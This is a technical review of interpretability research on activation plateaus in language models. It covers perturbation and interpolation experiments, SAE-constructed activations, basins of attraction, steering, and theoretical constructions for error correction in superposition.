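However, the average that replaces the MLP output may be a vector the model never produces from text. Most steps lie on one plateau or the other, so the average is roughly a blend of the layer's outputs for "big" and "in". The later layers then work from a stream that doesn't match either prompt, even at the two ends of the path. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) shows how a mismatch can mislead. When single MLP outputs were copied from one run into another, most middle layers appeared to reduce the effect under study by 5 to 20 per cent. The paper treats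 these reductions as an artefact of combining parts of two runs. Freezing GPT-2 Large's MLP outputs at their values for one prompt, and then for the other, would show whether the straight curve depends on using the average.

Freezing all the MLP layers may also remove much more of the variation than freezing all the attention layers. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) reports that attention outputs become smaller relative to MLP outputs as depth increases, apart from a rise in the final layer of GPT models. This difference weakens the comparison between the two freezes, but it does not undermine the finding that the plateau survives when attention is frozen. Freezing the MLP layers a few at a time would reduce the problem. It would also show whether the sharpening comes from many blocks, as the recorded curves suggest, or from a few that the others depend on.

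Freezing an MLP layer removes its linear response to the perturbation as well as any switching of neurons. The linear response alone could cancel small changes, but it is proportional to the perturbation at every size, so a flat stretch followed by a steep one requires a nonlinear operation. With attention frozen, the only nonlinear operations left are GELU and layer normalisation, and plateaus survive in the version of the model without normalisation. GELU is therefore the likely source of the curve's shape, and the GELU function bends mostly where a neuron's input is near zero.

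The argument by elimination has a gap because it combines one result from the original GPT-2 Large with another from a fine-tuned copy. Freezing attention in the copy would close this gap. Even then, the result would only be evidence that neurons near their thresholds are involved in the *boundary*. On the plateau, the neurons might be off and unresponsive, on and cancelling one another, or on and cancelling the perturbation. A more specific intervention could distinguish these cases. GELU multiplies each neuron's input $z$ by a gate, $\Phi(z)$. An experimenter could hold every gate at its value for the first prompt and let $z$ vary, which keeps the linear response but prevents any neuron from switching. Doing this only for the neurons that change sign at the boundary would test whether they cause the jump or merely accompany it.

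Many models newer than GPT-2 Large (2019) use a different kind of MLP layer. A Llama-style layer computes a gate and a value with separate sets of weights, then multiplies the two. *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) trained small models of this type, with 8 layers and about 34 million parameters, and removed the nonlinear function from the gate. The models still predicted text almost as well, because the multiplication is itself nonlinear. A product of two linear quantities has no threshold and no flat stretch. If plateaus appeared at full strength in such a model, thresholds in individual neurons could not be necessary for them, and the MLP layers would have to produce the same curve another way.

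## How plateaus depend on training and on realistic activations

If a transformer's nonlinear functions, normalisations and skip connections produced plateaus on their own, an untrained model with random weights would have them too. Janiak and colleagues tested this on copies of the 1- and 7-billion-parameter OLMo models saved during training. They also compared finished models of different sizes, including Qwen2 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

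### Sharpness over training and model size

They drew 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from a collection of English books. For each pair, they moved the last token's activation after the first layer in a straight line from its value in passage A to its value in passage B, stopping at 50 evenly spaced positions. At each position they recorded $d(\alpha)$, the distance between the resulting final activation and the original one, with $\alpha$ running from 0 to 1. Their measure of sharpness is the steepest slope of the relative distance:

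$$S = \max_\alpha \frac{d'(\alpha)}{d(1)}$$

A straight curve has a sharpness of 1. A curve that rises only in the middle tenth of the path, at a steady rate, has a sharpness of 10.

The architecture does not seem to produce plateaus without training, since the median curve was close to a straight line when the weights were random. The curve became sharper as training progressed, although the sharpening levelled off earlier in OLMo-1B than in OLMo-7B. Among the fully trained models, larger ones had sharper curves.

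Depth may explain part of the effect of model size, since the curve in GPT-2 Large was sharper when the perturbation crossed more blocks. OLMo-1B has 16 layers and OLMo-7B has 32. Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B both have 28, so depth cannot explain a difference between the two Qwen2 models.

Random weights are also an imprecise control, because training changes both the size of the weights and their arrangement. Small weights keep the inputs to a smooth nonlinear function in a narrow range, where the function is nearly linear. Shuffling the entries of each trained weight matrix would destroy what the model had learned but keep the sizes, which would show whether size matters on its own.

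The median curve could sharpen because more pairs of passages come to lie on different plateaus, or because the boundaries between existing plateaus narrow. Janiak and colleagues took planes through three real activations and coloured each point by how close the model's output was to each of the three original outputs. For OLMo-7B with random weights, the colours blended smoothly. As training progressed to 2.75 trillion tokens, solid patches appeared and the borders between them sharpened. In some planes, a patch seemed to split in two. Both changes therefore seem to occur, but a few planes are not enough to measure how much each contributes.

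Janiak and colleagues suggest that plateaus follow differences in meaning. In Qwen2-0.5B, the pairs with a sharpness below 1.2 consistently ended in the same token, and the pairs above 10 ended in different ones. This is partly because the model reads passage A throughout and only the last token's activation changes, so the path ends with B's last token in A's context. After a single layer, two activations for "the" probably differ little, so swapping them may hardly affect the output. Dividing by that small final distance would hide any damping.

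The hand-picked pairs are better evidence because the prompts in each pair share a context. The curve between "In the quiet library, students flipped through pages of" and the same prompt with "in" instead of "of" was nearly straight, even though the last tokens differ. But there are only six such pairs, and the difference between similar and dissimilar pairs was smaller in the larger Qwen2 models.

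Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries*, showed that infinitely wide networks with random weights stretch their input space in a highly symmetric way. Networks trained to classify lose this symmetry and magnify the areas along the boundaries between classes. Predicting the next token is also classification, with one class per vocabulary entry. If language models do the same, training could sharpen the curves by stretching the space near the boundaries, without shrinking the response elsewhere. An experimenter could check this by applying the same small perturbation at every checkpoint and measuring the absolute response.

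The evidence on training comes from the two OLMo models, but plateaus appear in many others. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later did find plateaus in Gemma-2-9B and in five models from other families. They rotated activations at layer 2 and measured the response at layer 40, and this difference in method may explain the disagreement. They used only trained models and started only from real activations, so they confirmed that plateaus exist but did not test whether plateaus depend on training or on realistic activations.

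### Plateaus and polytopes

A ReLU network is linear within flat-sided regions called polytopes. Three neurons reading two inputs divide the plane into at most seven polytopes, and a model with thousands of neurons per layer has far more. A transformer isn't exactly linear within a polytope because of attention and normalisation, but the polytope boundaries still mark where its neurons switch on or off.

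To compare plateaus with polytopes in Qwen2-0.5B, Janiak and colleagues counted how many of the last MLP layer's 4,864 gates had different signs at the two ends of each interpolation. A change of sign corresponds roughly to a ReLU neuron switching on or off. Typically hundreds or thousands of gates had changed sign, although the output seemed to cross only one plateau boundary. They call the count a weak lower bound on the number of polytope boundaries crossed, since it leaves out the 23 earlier layers and any gate that switched and then switched back.

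However, the count doesn't show where along the path the gates switched. By the last layer, the activation itself changes little, then sharply, then little again, so most of that layer's gates might switch together at the boundary. *Activation Plateaus* reports step-by-step counts from GPT-2 Large, in which the rate of sign changes per unit of movement rose only moderately at the boundary. This implies that neurons switch on the plateaus too. In early layers, where the activation still moves at a fairly steady pace, one plateau probably covers many polytopes. Its flatness then depends on how the contributions of many neurons combine, and there is no reason to expect random weights to combine them in this way.

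### Activations built from SAE directions

Training might make a model robust around any activation with the right ingredients, or only around activations close to those it computes from text. Giglemiani and colleagues examined this in GPT-2 small by building artificial activations out of SAE directions. An SAE approximates an activation as

$$a \approx b + \sum_i c_i\,d_i$$

where $b$ is a fixed vector, the $d_i$ are directions from the SAE's dictionary and the $c_i$ say how strongly each is present. At the point they studied, real activations used about 21 directions on average. The strongest accounted for about 49 per cent of the total strength and the next for about 10. Directions that occurred together also tended to overlap, with an average cosine similarity of 0.29.

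The researchers built each artificial activation by keeping the strengths $c_i$ of a real one and replacing its directions. They used three recipes:

- **Random choice** picks the replacements without further conditions.
- **Frequency matching** replaces each direction with one of the ten that the SAE uses about equally often.
- **Structure matching** first replaces the strongest direction with one of similar frequency, whose cosine similarity to the original is as close as possible to 0.42, the average between two real activations once $b$ is subtracted. It then chooses the remaining directions so that each overlaps with the new strongest direction as much as its predecessor did with the old one.

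Their plateau test compared real activations with the normally distributed, frequency-matched and structure-matched ones. Real activations tolerated the largest perturbations. Structure-matched activations tolerated about as little as normally distributed ones, and frequency-matched activations tolerated the least.

An SAE reconstructs activations imperfectly, but this error is not the main reason the artificial activations lack plateaus. Giglemiani and colleagues encoded real activations with the SAE and decoded them again. These reconstructions consist of the same kind of directions as the artificial activations and have the same reconstruction error, yet they had plateaus. The result also shows that a close approximation to a vector the model computed is enough to produce a plateau.

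The recipes leave out much of the structure of real activations. Structure matching controls how each direction overlaps with the strongest one, but not how the other directions overlap with each other. It also does not control which directions occur together in text, so it could combine a direction for French with one for Python code. Giglemiani and colleagues acknowledge that even the overlaps they tried to control do not closely match those in real activations.

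Activation length may also contribute, because overlapping directions add up to a longer vector than perpendicular ones. A rough calculation from the figures above suggests that replacing all the directions with mutually perpendicular ones would shorten their sum by about a quarter. A perturbation of fixed length would then rotate the activation by a larger angle. None of the recipes holds activation length constant, so repeating the test with rotations instead of fixed-length perturbations would show how much of the difference remains.

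In a separate experiment, Giglemiani and colleagues started from real activations and moved towards each kind of target. They recorded where the response curve was steepest, both as an absolute distance and as a fraction of the distance to the target.

| Target | Average length of perturbation at steepest point | Average share of the way to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 20.6 | 52% |
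| Structure-matched | 21.7 | 56% |
| Frequency-matched | 24.9 | 57% |
| Randomly chosen directions | 25.7 | 55% |
| Normally distributed vector | 26.2 | 65% |

Structure-matched targets behave almost like real ones when measured by length, and Giglemiani and colleagues conclude that the relationships between directions matter. But structure matching also places the target closer to the start than frequency matching does, and it has no advantage over choosing directions at random when measured as a share of the path. The paper says in its text that both matched recipes beat random choice on this measure too, but its table shows the opposite. The plateau test is therefore stronger evidence that real activations have additional structure, although it covers only one layer of one small model.

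### Learned robustness, basins or a surface

Learned robustness is the simplest explanation of these results. Chan argues that a model that predicts well must give similar outputs for similar inputs, whatever the mechanism. This fits the findings that untrained models have no plateaus and that plateaus are weak around artificial activations. However, training could also produce basins of attraction, or a mechanism that returns displaced activations to the region of real ones, so the checkpoint results do not favour learned robustness over either of these explanations.

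If plateaus reflect learned robustness, their boundaries should depend on what the model has to output. "The Louvre is in" and "The capital of France is" should both be followed by "Paris". If the final activations for two such prompts are nearly the same, moving from one to the other should cause little absolute change, even if their early activations are far apart. The similar prompts that Janiak and colleagues chose do not test this well, because relative distance hides how small the absolute change is. In another relevant test, Nonaka plans to train small networks on tasks such as classification and approximating continuous functions to see which tasks lead to plateaus. Classification rewards constant outputs within a class, whereas a continuous function usually requires the output to change with the input.

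A basin of attraction is a region from which successive layers move activations towards a common state. The basin account therefore predicts that two nearby activations in the same basin should move closer together as they pass through the layers, as well as produce similar outputs.

Finlayson and colleagues argue that Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B have basins. Blocks in these models generally lengthened real activations a little, but at many layers they shortened random ones with the same mean and covariance. To shorten an activation, a block has to add an output that points partly in the opposite direction, which is unlikely to happen by chance in thousands of dimensions. At the layer that best separated real from random activations, a real activation grew more than a random one in 96.5 to 99.7 per cent of comparisons, depending on the model. The difference was much less reliable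 in the final layers.

As the random activations passed through more layers, they began to grow at about the same rate as real ones. Finlayson and colleagues take this as evidence that the model moves them to a more natural region. However, two very different activations can grow at the same rate. The rates could also converge because the artificial vector becomes a smaller share of the residual stream, without any layer correcting it. Measuring the distance to the nearest real activations at every layer would test the claim more directly.

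A steering experiment gives some evidence that the basins affect the model's output. Steering means adding a fixed vector to an activation to change the model's behaviour, in this case to make Llama continue English text in Chinese. Finlayson and colleagues found two stretches along the English-to-Chinese direction where the later activation changed slowly, separated by a zone of fast change. English activations lay in one slow stretch and Chinese ones in the other. They then chose the steering strength for each token so that the activation landed where the change was slowest on the Chinese side. On 10,000 tokens of web text, the model's top prediction was Chinese 77.9 per cent of the time, compared with 74.8 per cent for the best fixed strength. The improvement is modest, and some of it might come simply from adjusting the strength for each token. The only other per-token method they tested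 was an upper bound, which chose each strength by its effect on the output and reached 82.4 per cent.

*Transformer Dynamics* (2025) reports mixed results on whether perturbed activations return to their usual path. The experimenters moved activations to new positions and followed them through the remaining layers. The activations recovered fairly well after changes at layers 7, 15 and 23. They often ended far from the average path after changes at layer 0, and changes at layer 31 had even more drastic effects. The failure at layer 31 is weak evidence about basins because hardly any layers remain to correct a change. The failure at layer 0 is harder to explain if early activations lie in wide basins, unless the new positions were outside them. The decay of the injected vector in *Detecting the Disturbance* fits the basin account better, although the vector could also have rotated into other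 directions.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim added the interpretation that real activations lie near a low-dimensional surface and that later layers return displaced activations to it. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) supports the first part. It describes 100 million activations from each of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B as many locally linear patches, which together form curved surfaces of related meanings. Gemma's patches tend to group activations by token and Llama's by meaning.

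Patches of this kind could explain the results with SAE directions. A reconstruction stays near the patch of the original activation, whereas an arbitrary combination of directions may lie between patches even if each direction is realistic. The greater sensitivity to perturbations towards real activations also fits, if these perturbations stay closer to the surface than those towards random vectors. But the patches only describe where real activations lie, not what the later layers do with an activation that has left its patch.

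*Activation Plateaus* suggests that a plateau boundary may be where the path leaves the region of the training data. It cites Novak and colleagues (2018), who found that networks are less sensitive to changes near their training data. A straight path between two patches of training data would leave one and enter the other, so we might expect two boundaries or a wide sensitive stretch, but interpolations usually show a single narrow boundary. A single boundary is easier to explain if the later layers return each displaced activation to the nearest patch, because the output would then jump once, where the nearest patch changes. Neighbouring basins would also produce a single jump.

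A more direct test could be to move an activation a fixed distance along the directions in which its patch extends, move it the same distance perpendicular to them, and follow both changes through the layers. If later layers return activations to a surface, only the perpendicular change should shrink. If the activation lies in a basin, both changes should shrink unless one of them carries it into another basin. Learned robustness predicts little effect on the output whenever the change leaves the correct next word the same, but it makes no prediction about the layers in between.

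## The theory that superposition requires error correction

Superposition produces interference, and in a deep model this noise could build up until later layers can no longer read the features. A model that prevented this by removing small deviations would also remove an experimenter's small perturbation. This theory led Heimersheim and Mendel to look for plateaus.

### How much noise overlapping features make

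In GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, two random unit vectors typically have a dot product of about ±0.036. Suppose 100 features are active with strength 1, and a layer reads an inactive feature by taking the dot product of its direction with the activation. Each active feature contributes about 0.036 with a random sign. The contributions partly cancel, so the total is about $\sqrt{100} \times 0.036 = 0.36$, compared with 3.6 if they all had the same sign. In general, $k$ active features in $d$ dimensions produce noise of order $\sqrt{k/d}$. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula for random feature directions.

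An active feature should read about 1 and an inactive one about 0, so a layer could place a threshold at 0.5. Normally distributed noise of 0.36 exceeds that threshold about 8 per cent of the time. Heimersheim and Mendel assume roughly 100 active features out of 20,000, so about 1,650 inactive features would look active. With 13 active features, only about one would. The SAE that Giglemiani and colleagues used described an average activation with about 21 directions, which would give about 25 errors. But directions that occurred together in that SAE overlapped by 0.29 on average, far more than random directions would, so interference between related features could be much stronger than in this calculation.

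Computing with features requires more dimensions than reading them. Li and colleagues calculated how many dimensions a single layer of threshold units needs to compute the logical AND of every pair of features. Their formulas, which are exact only for very large numbers of features, give roughly 3,000 to 4,400 dimensions for 20,000 features with 21 active. The result depends on how strictly errors are counted and where the thresholds are set. A model with 768 dimensions would have to compute fewer combinations, tolerate some errors or arrange its feature directions better than at random.

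Noise can also grow from layer to layer. One ReLU neuron can compute the AND of two on-or-off features as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$. If both features are off, the input stays well below zero and the neuron removes any small errors. If both are on, the errors add, so two independent errors of equal size produce one that is $\sqrt2$ times as large. If every layer multiplied existing noise by this factor and added fresh noise of 0.05, the noise after 12 layers would be about 3.2, more than three times a signal of 1. If each layer added the same fresh noise but did not amplify the old noise, the total would be only 0.17.

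### A correction layer between computing layers

The paper behind the plateau prediction describes one way to stop this growth. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, write an activation as a sum of feature directions,

$$a(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{m} f_k(x)\,\phi_k$$

where there are more features $m$ than dimensions $d$. Each $f_k$ is 0 or 1, and at most $s$ of them are 1 for any input, with $s$ much smaller than $d$. A feature counts as represented with error $\varepsilon$ if some read-off vector $r_k$ satisfies $|r_k\cdot a(x) - f_k(x)| < \varepsilon$ for every input.

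Their basic task is to compute the AND of every pair of features. With 1,000 features, using one neuron per pair would require 499,500 neurons. In their construction, each neuron instead adds up a random subset of the features and subtracts 1, so it becomes active only if at least two features in its subset are on. To read the AND of features A and B, one averages the neurons whose subsets contain both. Some of these neurons may be active because of A and an unrelated feature C, but few subsets contain all three, so averaging dilutes the error. If the inputs are not in superposition, the error falls roughly as $1/\sqrt d$, and the required width grows only as a power of $\log m$.

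A deep network could repeat this layer to compute a long chain of logical operations, but its error could then grow exponentially. Hänni and colleagues therefore insert a correction layer after every computing layer, which doubles the depth. The correction layer works in four steps:

1. It reads every feature from the noisy activation.
2. It writes each reading, with random signs, to a new random set of about $\sqrt{d/s}$ neurons.
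3. Each neuron rounds its total to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2. The rounding function is a staircase built from pairs of ReLUs, and it gives the right answer if the total is off by less than 1/3.
4. The rounded values, rescaled, become the new activation.

Rounding can fail if the accumulated noise exceeds 1/3, or if three or more active features share a neuron and push its total beyond the staircase. The paper bounds both kinds of failure. Up to logarithmic factors, the correction works if the incoming error is below

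$$\frac{d^{1/4}}{m^{1/2}s^{1/4}}$$

and leaves an error of about $\sqrt{s/d}$. Below that limit, the bound on the outgoing error does not depend on the size of the incoming one. This resembles a plateau: small errors make no difference, but the output can change once they pass the limit.

The remaining $\sqrt{s/d}$ is the same interference as before, now from the new feature directions. The network can continue only if this interference is small enough for the next correction layer to remove. If the number of active features is fixed, this condition allows $m$ to grow roughly as $d^{3/2}$. The full theorem gives a width of about $m^{2/3}s^2$, again up to logarithmic factors, and holds for all but a negligible fraction of sparse inputs.

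These statements are about growth rates, and the construction may be inefficient at realistic widths. With 10,000 neurons and 4 active features, the fresh interference is about 0.02. If there are $m$ features in total, each neuron adds up the readings of about $m/200$ of them, so its error is about $0.02\sqrt{m/200}$. If the rounding limit must be four standard deviations away, the construction can hold only about 3,500 features, fewer than the number of dimensions. Connecting each feature to fewer neurons might improve this, but the theorem doesn't establish how well the method works at that size.

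### Removing the noise exactly

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) presents a different construction that removes the interference completely. The inputs and outputs of every layer are also in superposition here. A random matrix $C$ of zeros and ones compresses the on-or-off features $y$ into a shorter vector $x = Cy$. A matrix $D$ then decompresses $x$ by averaging the entries that belong to each feature. The result is 1 for active features, or slightly more because of overlap, and close to 0 for inactive ones.

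Their simplest example rearranges the features in a fixed order given by a permutation matrix $P$. The network computes

$$CPD\,x = C(Py) + C(P\epsilon), \qquad \epsilon = DCy - y$$

The first term is the desired output and the second is noise. With enough neurons, the noise on each entry is below 1/4. A few layers of biases and ReLUs then turn values below 1/2 into 0 and values close to 1 into exactly 1.

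For ANDs, the main method gives each output its own random set of neurons, which Adler and Shavit call an output channel. The output's two inputs write to that set, and a bias of −1 leaves the neurons active only if both inputs are on. Overlap between channels produces some false activity, which a further round of decompressing and compressing reduces by averaging. Thresholds remove the rest, so the output is exact and can serve as the input to another computation of any length.

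Up to logarithmic factors, the method computes $m$ chosen ANDs with about $\sqrt m$ neurons. A network ten times as wide can therefore compute about 100 times as many features, compared with about 32 times as many for the construction by Hänni and colleagues. But the basic version allows only two active features. Supporting $v$ active features multiplies the number of neurons by a factor of order $v2^v\log m$. At $v = 21$, the term $v2^v$ alone is about 44 million, so the method could not operate with as many active features as the SAE found in GPT-2 small.

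### Whether correction is necessary

Neither paper proves that a network computing in superposition must correct errors. Hänni and colleagues say only that errors in the naive version could grow exponentially, and show that a correction layer prevents this. They also prove that a single layer without a correction step can compute a shallow circuit in superposition. The number of neurons it needs grows exponentially with the circuit's depth, so a network computing a deep circuit can be narrower if it corrects errors.

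One of their results concerns the need for a gap between a feature's readings when it is on and when it is off. If these readings can be arbitrarily close together, there are cases in which no MLP layer can make the AND of two such features linearly readable. A network must therefore keep noise from closing the gap. It could do this by correcting errors, but also by keeping fewer features active or by using its features for only a few steps.

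Adler and Shavit also use a counting argument to prove a lower bound on network size. A fixed architecture can compute different sets of ANDs only if its parameters differ from one set to another. The parameters therefore need at least on the order of $m\log m$ bits, which takes about $\sqrt{m\log m}$ neurons in the kind of network they build. The bound holds for any method of computation, with or without noise, so it doesn't imply that error correction is needed.

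Heimersheim and Mendel wrote that toy models "seem to imply" a need for some form of error correction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim make the stronger claim that a network must correct interference to compute in superposition, citing Hänni and colleagues. That claim is plausible for long computations in which each step amplifies noise, but the cited theorems do not prove it for transformers.

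Both constructions also use networks without skip connections, so each layer replaces the previous activation. In a transformer, a correction layer would have to cancel the noise that the skip connection carries forward. Later layers could instead leave the noise in the residual stream and use thresholds to filter it out of their own inputs. Either approach protects the computed features, but only cancellation would make a perturbation smaller.

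### The prediction about directions

By the same arithmetic as in Chan's argument, a random perturbation of length 5 changes a typical feature's reading by only about 0.18, while one of the same length along the feature's direction changes it by 5. A threshold between these values would block the random perturbation and let the one along the feature's direction through. The theory therefore predicts a wider plateau in random directions than in feature directions.

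To compare this with GPT-2 small, suppose an activation of length 56 consists of 100 nearly perpendicular features of equal strength. Each has a strength of 5.6, and the interference on an inactive feature is about 2.0. A perturbation of length 5 along a feature direction nearly switches that feature on. A random perturbation of length 38, the distance at the 40° edge of the plateau, adds noise of 1.4 to each feature. Independent noise adds in squares, so the total rises only from 2.0 to about 2.4. The rotation also weakens the existing features by 23 per cent. On this account, the plateau can be wide because a random perturbation adds little to the noise the model already handles.

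Moving towards another real activation should have an intermediate effect. Heimersheim and Mendel estimate that two activations differ in a couple of hundred features. A change of length 5 spread evenly over 200 features shifts each reading by about 0.35, twice as much as a random perturbation.

It is less clear whether real directions concentrate change and random directions spread it this neatly. When Heimersheim and Mendel passed random directions through an SAE, each direction activated between 10 and 20,000 features, most often around 30. They were unsure whether an SAE was suitable for this purpose.

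The simple version of the theory also does not easily explain why GPT-2 small is more sensitive around random activations. Li and colleagues show that when feature directions are random, the only property of an activation that affects the noise on inactive features is its length. A random vector of typical length should therefore leave nearly every feature below its threshold, which would put the vector on its own plateau.

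Matching the mean and covariance to real activations might avoid this problem. Suppose a feature has strength 6 in half of all texts and is absent from the rest. The matched normal distribution has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 3 along that direction, so 38 per cent of its readings lie between 1.5 and 4.5, where real readings never fall. A threshold near 3 would make the model sensitive in that range. A feature that appears in one text in a thousand would not have this effect, because almost all matched readings would be close to zero, so common features would have to produce most of the contrast.

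Heimersheim and Mendel also predicted from the theory that adding or removing a few SAE features should leave an activation on a plateau. Giglemiani and colleagues went further and replaced all the SAE directions, and the resulting activations tolerated little perturbation. If SAE directions were the model's features and the model corrected each one separately, those activations should have had plateaus. So either the SAE directions are poor approximations of the features, or the model's robustness depends on which features occur together.

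### A network built to remove noise

Hänni and colleagues chose the weights of their correction layer by hand. Dmitry Vaintrob, a co-author, wanted to know what a network would learn if trained to remove noise. *A tale of three theories* (Vaintrob, 2026) describes a network that receives a vector with one entry per feature. Two or three entries are 1 and the rest are 0, plus a small amount of Gaussian noise on every entry. The network must output the vector without the noise. It has one hidden layer with fewer neurons than features, for example 1,024 neurons for 3,072 features, so the neurons have to represent the features in superposition.

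Perfect reconstruction is impossible through such a narrow layer. Ordinary squared error would also be low for a useless solution. If only two entries should be 1, an all-zero output has a total squared error of just 2. Vaintrob therefore gave more weight to errors on active features. The hidden neurons apply $\tanh^3$, the cube of the hyperbolic tangent, which is flat at zero and levels off at −1 and 1.

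After training, most of the weights from features to neurons were close to zero, and the rest clustered near −1.5 and 1.5. The positions and signs of these strong weights looked random. Vaintrob's explanation is that the features outnumber the neurons, so they can't all be perpendicular to each other. Even an orderly arrangement can't make every pair perpendicular, and a random one does about as well as any other.

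Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used this finding to build a version without training the individual weights. It computes

$$y = c_{\text{out}}\,E^{\top}\tanh^3(c_{\text{in}}\,E\,x)$$

where $E$ is a random matrix of −1s, 0s and 1s. They adjusted only the two scaling factors and the proportion of nonzero entries. In their network with 8,192 features and 1,024 neurons, a tenth of the entries are nonzero, so each feature connects to about 102 neurons.

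The network separates signal from noise mainly by pooling those neurons. An active feature pushes each neuron up or down by one unit before scaling. The output layer uses the same signs, so the feature's 102 contributions add up, while contributions from unrelated features mostly cancel. Pooling is necessary because each neuron receives noise from about 819 inputs. With the noise variance of 0.03 that they used, the combined noise has a standard deviation of about 5, five times the contribution of one active feature. The flat ends of $\tanh^3$ limit how much any single noisy neuron can contribute.

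This network may not reduce the noise overall. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim report a signal-to-noise ratio of about 2, whereas an active entry in the input is 5.8 times the standard deviation of the noise. If the two ratios are comparable, the network recovers the features through a narrow layer but does not make them cleaner than they were in the input.

The perturbation test used a noise-free input with two active features. About four fifths of the neurons connect to neither active feature, so they start at zero, where $\tanh^3$ is flat. A perturbation of length 1 along an inactive feature changes the inputs of 102 neurons by 1 each. A random perturbation of the same length changes all 1,024 inputs by about 0.32. The sum of the squared changes is the same in both cases, but cubing gives more weight to larger changes. For small perturbations, the hidden layer responds about 2.6 times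 as strongly to the feature direction as to a random one.

Because this response grows with the cube of the perturbation's length, a random perturbation must be about $2.6^{1/3} \approx 1.4$ times as long to have the same effect. This matches the measurements, in which perturbations along two features left the plateau at lengths of 4.1 to 4.3 and random ones at 5.93.

The network therefore shows how the predicted difference between directions can arise, but its plateau comes partly from the choice of activation function. Any neuron that starts at zero and applies $\tanh^3$ barely responds to small changes, whether or not the network uses superposition. Vaintrob chose this function because it simplifies the theory. He also trained a network with GELU and a softmax loss, which produced a more complicated pattern of weights, but he did not test its response to perturbations.

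### Graded features and trained networks

Rounding only works if features are either on or off. If a feature such as positive sentiment can have a strength of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, rounding it to 0 or 1 destroys information. Hänni and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may use graded features, and that many features may not be sparse. In a suggestion for improving SAEs, they mention a gentler filter that sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves larger ones unchanged. A model could use graded features with this filter, but the filter would remove noise only from inactive features. The model should therefore have a plateau for perturbations that slightly activate a new feature, but not for those that strengthen or weaken an active one.

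Plateaus also don't require superposition, as Chan argued in 2024. A network with one neuron per feature could use the same thresholds and ignore the same small changes. Hänni and colleagues themselves call the GPT-2 plateaus weak evidence for error correction. A more informative experiment would train Vaintrob's network with more neurons than features and again with fewer, then compare the plateaus. If superposition creates the need for correction, the plateaus should be more pronounced in the network with fewer neurons.

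Some evidence suggests that trained networks can learn parts of these constructions. Adler and Shavit report that later work by Adler and others found output channels in small networks trained by ordinary gradient descent. Hänni and colleagues prove that one can read the AND of any two features even from a random layer, if it is wide enough. So such computations are easy to find, but reading one from a model does not show that the model uses it.

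*Compressed Computation* (2025) describes toy models that compute every pairwise AND with dense circuits, whereas the constructions in both theoretical papers are sparse. It also points out that in earlier toy models with a narrow hidden layer, computation in superposition is hard to distinguish from other ways of compressing a computation. For example, a network with 50 neurons and 100 functions to compute might compute all of them approximately, or half of them well and the rest poorly.

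The type of error that training penalises may determine which solution the network learns. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues argued in 2025 that compressed computation is probably not computation in superposition. *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion for networks trained to minimise the fourth power of their errors. For example, a network that gets one of ten functions wrong by 1 has about the same total squared error as a network that gets all ten wrong by 0.32. Under the fourth power, the first network's error is about ten times the second's, so training favours computing every function approximately. Language models are instead trained on the log probability of the correct next token, so it is unclear which of these toy results applies to them.

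## Which directions the model damps least

The superposition theory predicts that a model responds sooner to perturbations along feature directions than along random ones. Testing this requires candidate feature directions and a fair set of other directions to compare them with. In 2024, most of the difficulty came from the comparison set, and correcting it weakened the first evidence from GPT-2.

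### SAE directions and a flawed baseline

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Jack Lindsey tested whether a small model responds strongly to the directions found by an SAE. He trained the SAE on the residual stream after the third layer of a four-layer transformer. For each SAE direction, he took texts in which it was active and either set its strength to zero or doubled it. These changes generally increased the model's loss more than other changes of the same length. Lindsey warned that isotropic random changes are a weak baseline, since SAE directions probably lie mostly in the dimensions that matter most to the model. He added stronger controls and presented the results as preliminary.

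Wes Gurnee's experiments on GPT-2 small, which Anthropic summarises in the same update, were less favourable to SAEs. Gurnee found that replacing an activation with the SAE's reconstruction changed the prediction 2.2 to 4.5 times as much, by average KL divergence, as replacing it with a random vector at the same distance from the original. If the SAE had captured what the model uses, the part it missed should have had little effect, but this comparison also used isotropic random vectors.

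Heimersheim and Mendel had already avoided isotropic directions when they found that the prediction changed sooner on the way to another real activation than on the way to a covariance-matched random one. Lee and Heimersheim found a flaw in using such directions as a baseline. Moving a fraction $s$ of the way from the original activation $a$ to a target $t$ gives

$$a + s(t-a) = (1-s)\,a + s\,t$$

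so the perturbation removes part of the original activation as well as adding something new. At layer 6 of GPT-2 small, two activations are on average 82 apart, and a perturbation of length 41 therefore removes half of $a$. A perturbation along an SAE direction removes nothing in this way. The difference matters because removal seems to be especially disruptive: in Lindsey's experiment, ablation had a much greater effect than doubling, although both move the activation by the same distance.

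The corrected baseline uses the difference between two other vectors, $t_1 - t_2$, which Lee and Heimersheim call a mixture. Adding it to $a$ leaves all of $a$ in place. In one version $t_1$ and $t_2$ are covariance-matched random vectors, and in the other they are real activations. If activations are sums of feature directions, the difference between two real activations is also a sum of feature directions, with some of them subtracted.

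Over about two million tokens, perturbations along directions computed by subtracting the original activation $a$ changed GPT-2 small's prediction more than perturbations along mixtures did. Mixtures of real activations had almost the same effect as mixtures of random vectors. Lee and Heimersheim conclude that subtracting $a$ probably influenced the 2024 finding that real directions matter more. Compared with the new baseline, SAE reconstruction errors had nearly the expected effect at layer 6, but at other layers their effect was sometimes larger or smaller than expected.

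The subtraction cannot be the whole explanation, because Heimersheim and Mendel's real and random directions both included it. The two also lead to different places. A path towards a real activation ends at a vector that the model could have computed from some text and that produces its own prediction, whereas adding a mixture of real activations does not lead to any particular text. The original contrast may therefore have shown that paths between plateaus reach a boundary early, rather than that their directions are closer to features, and in either case it is weak evidence about features.

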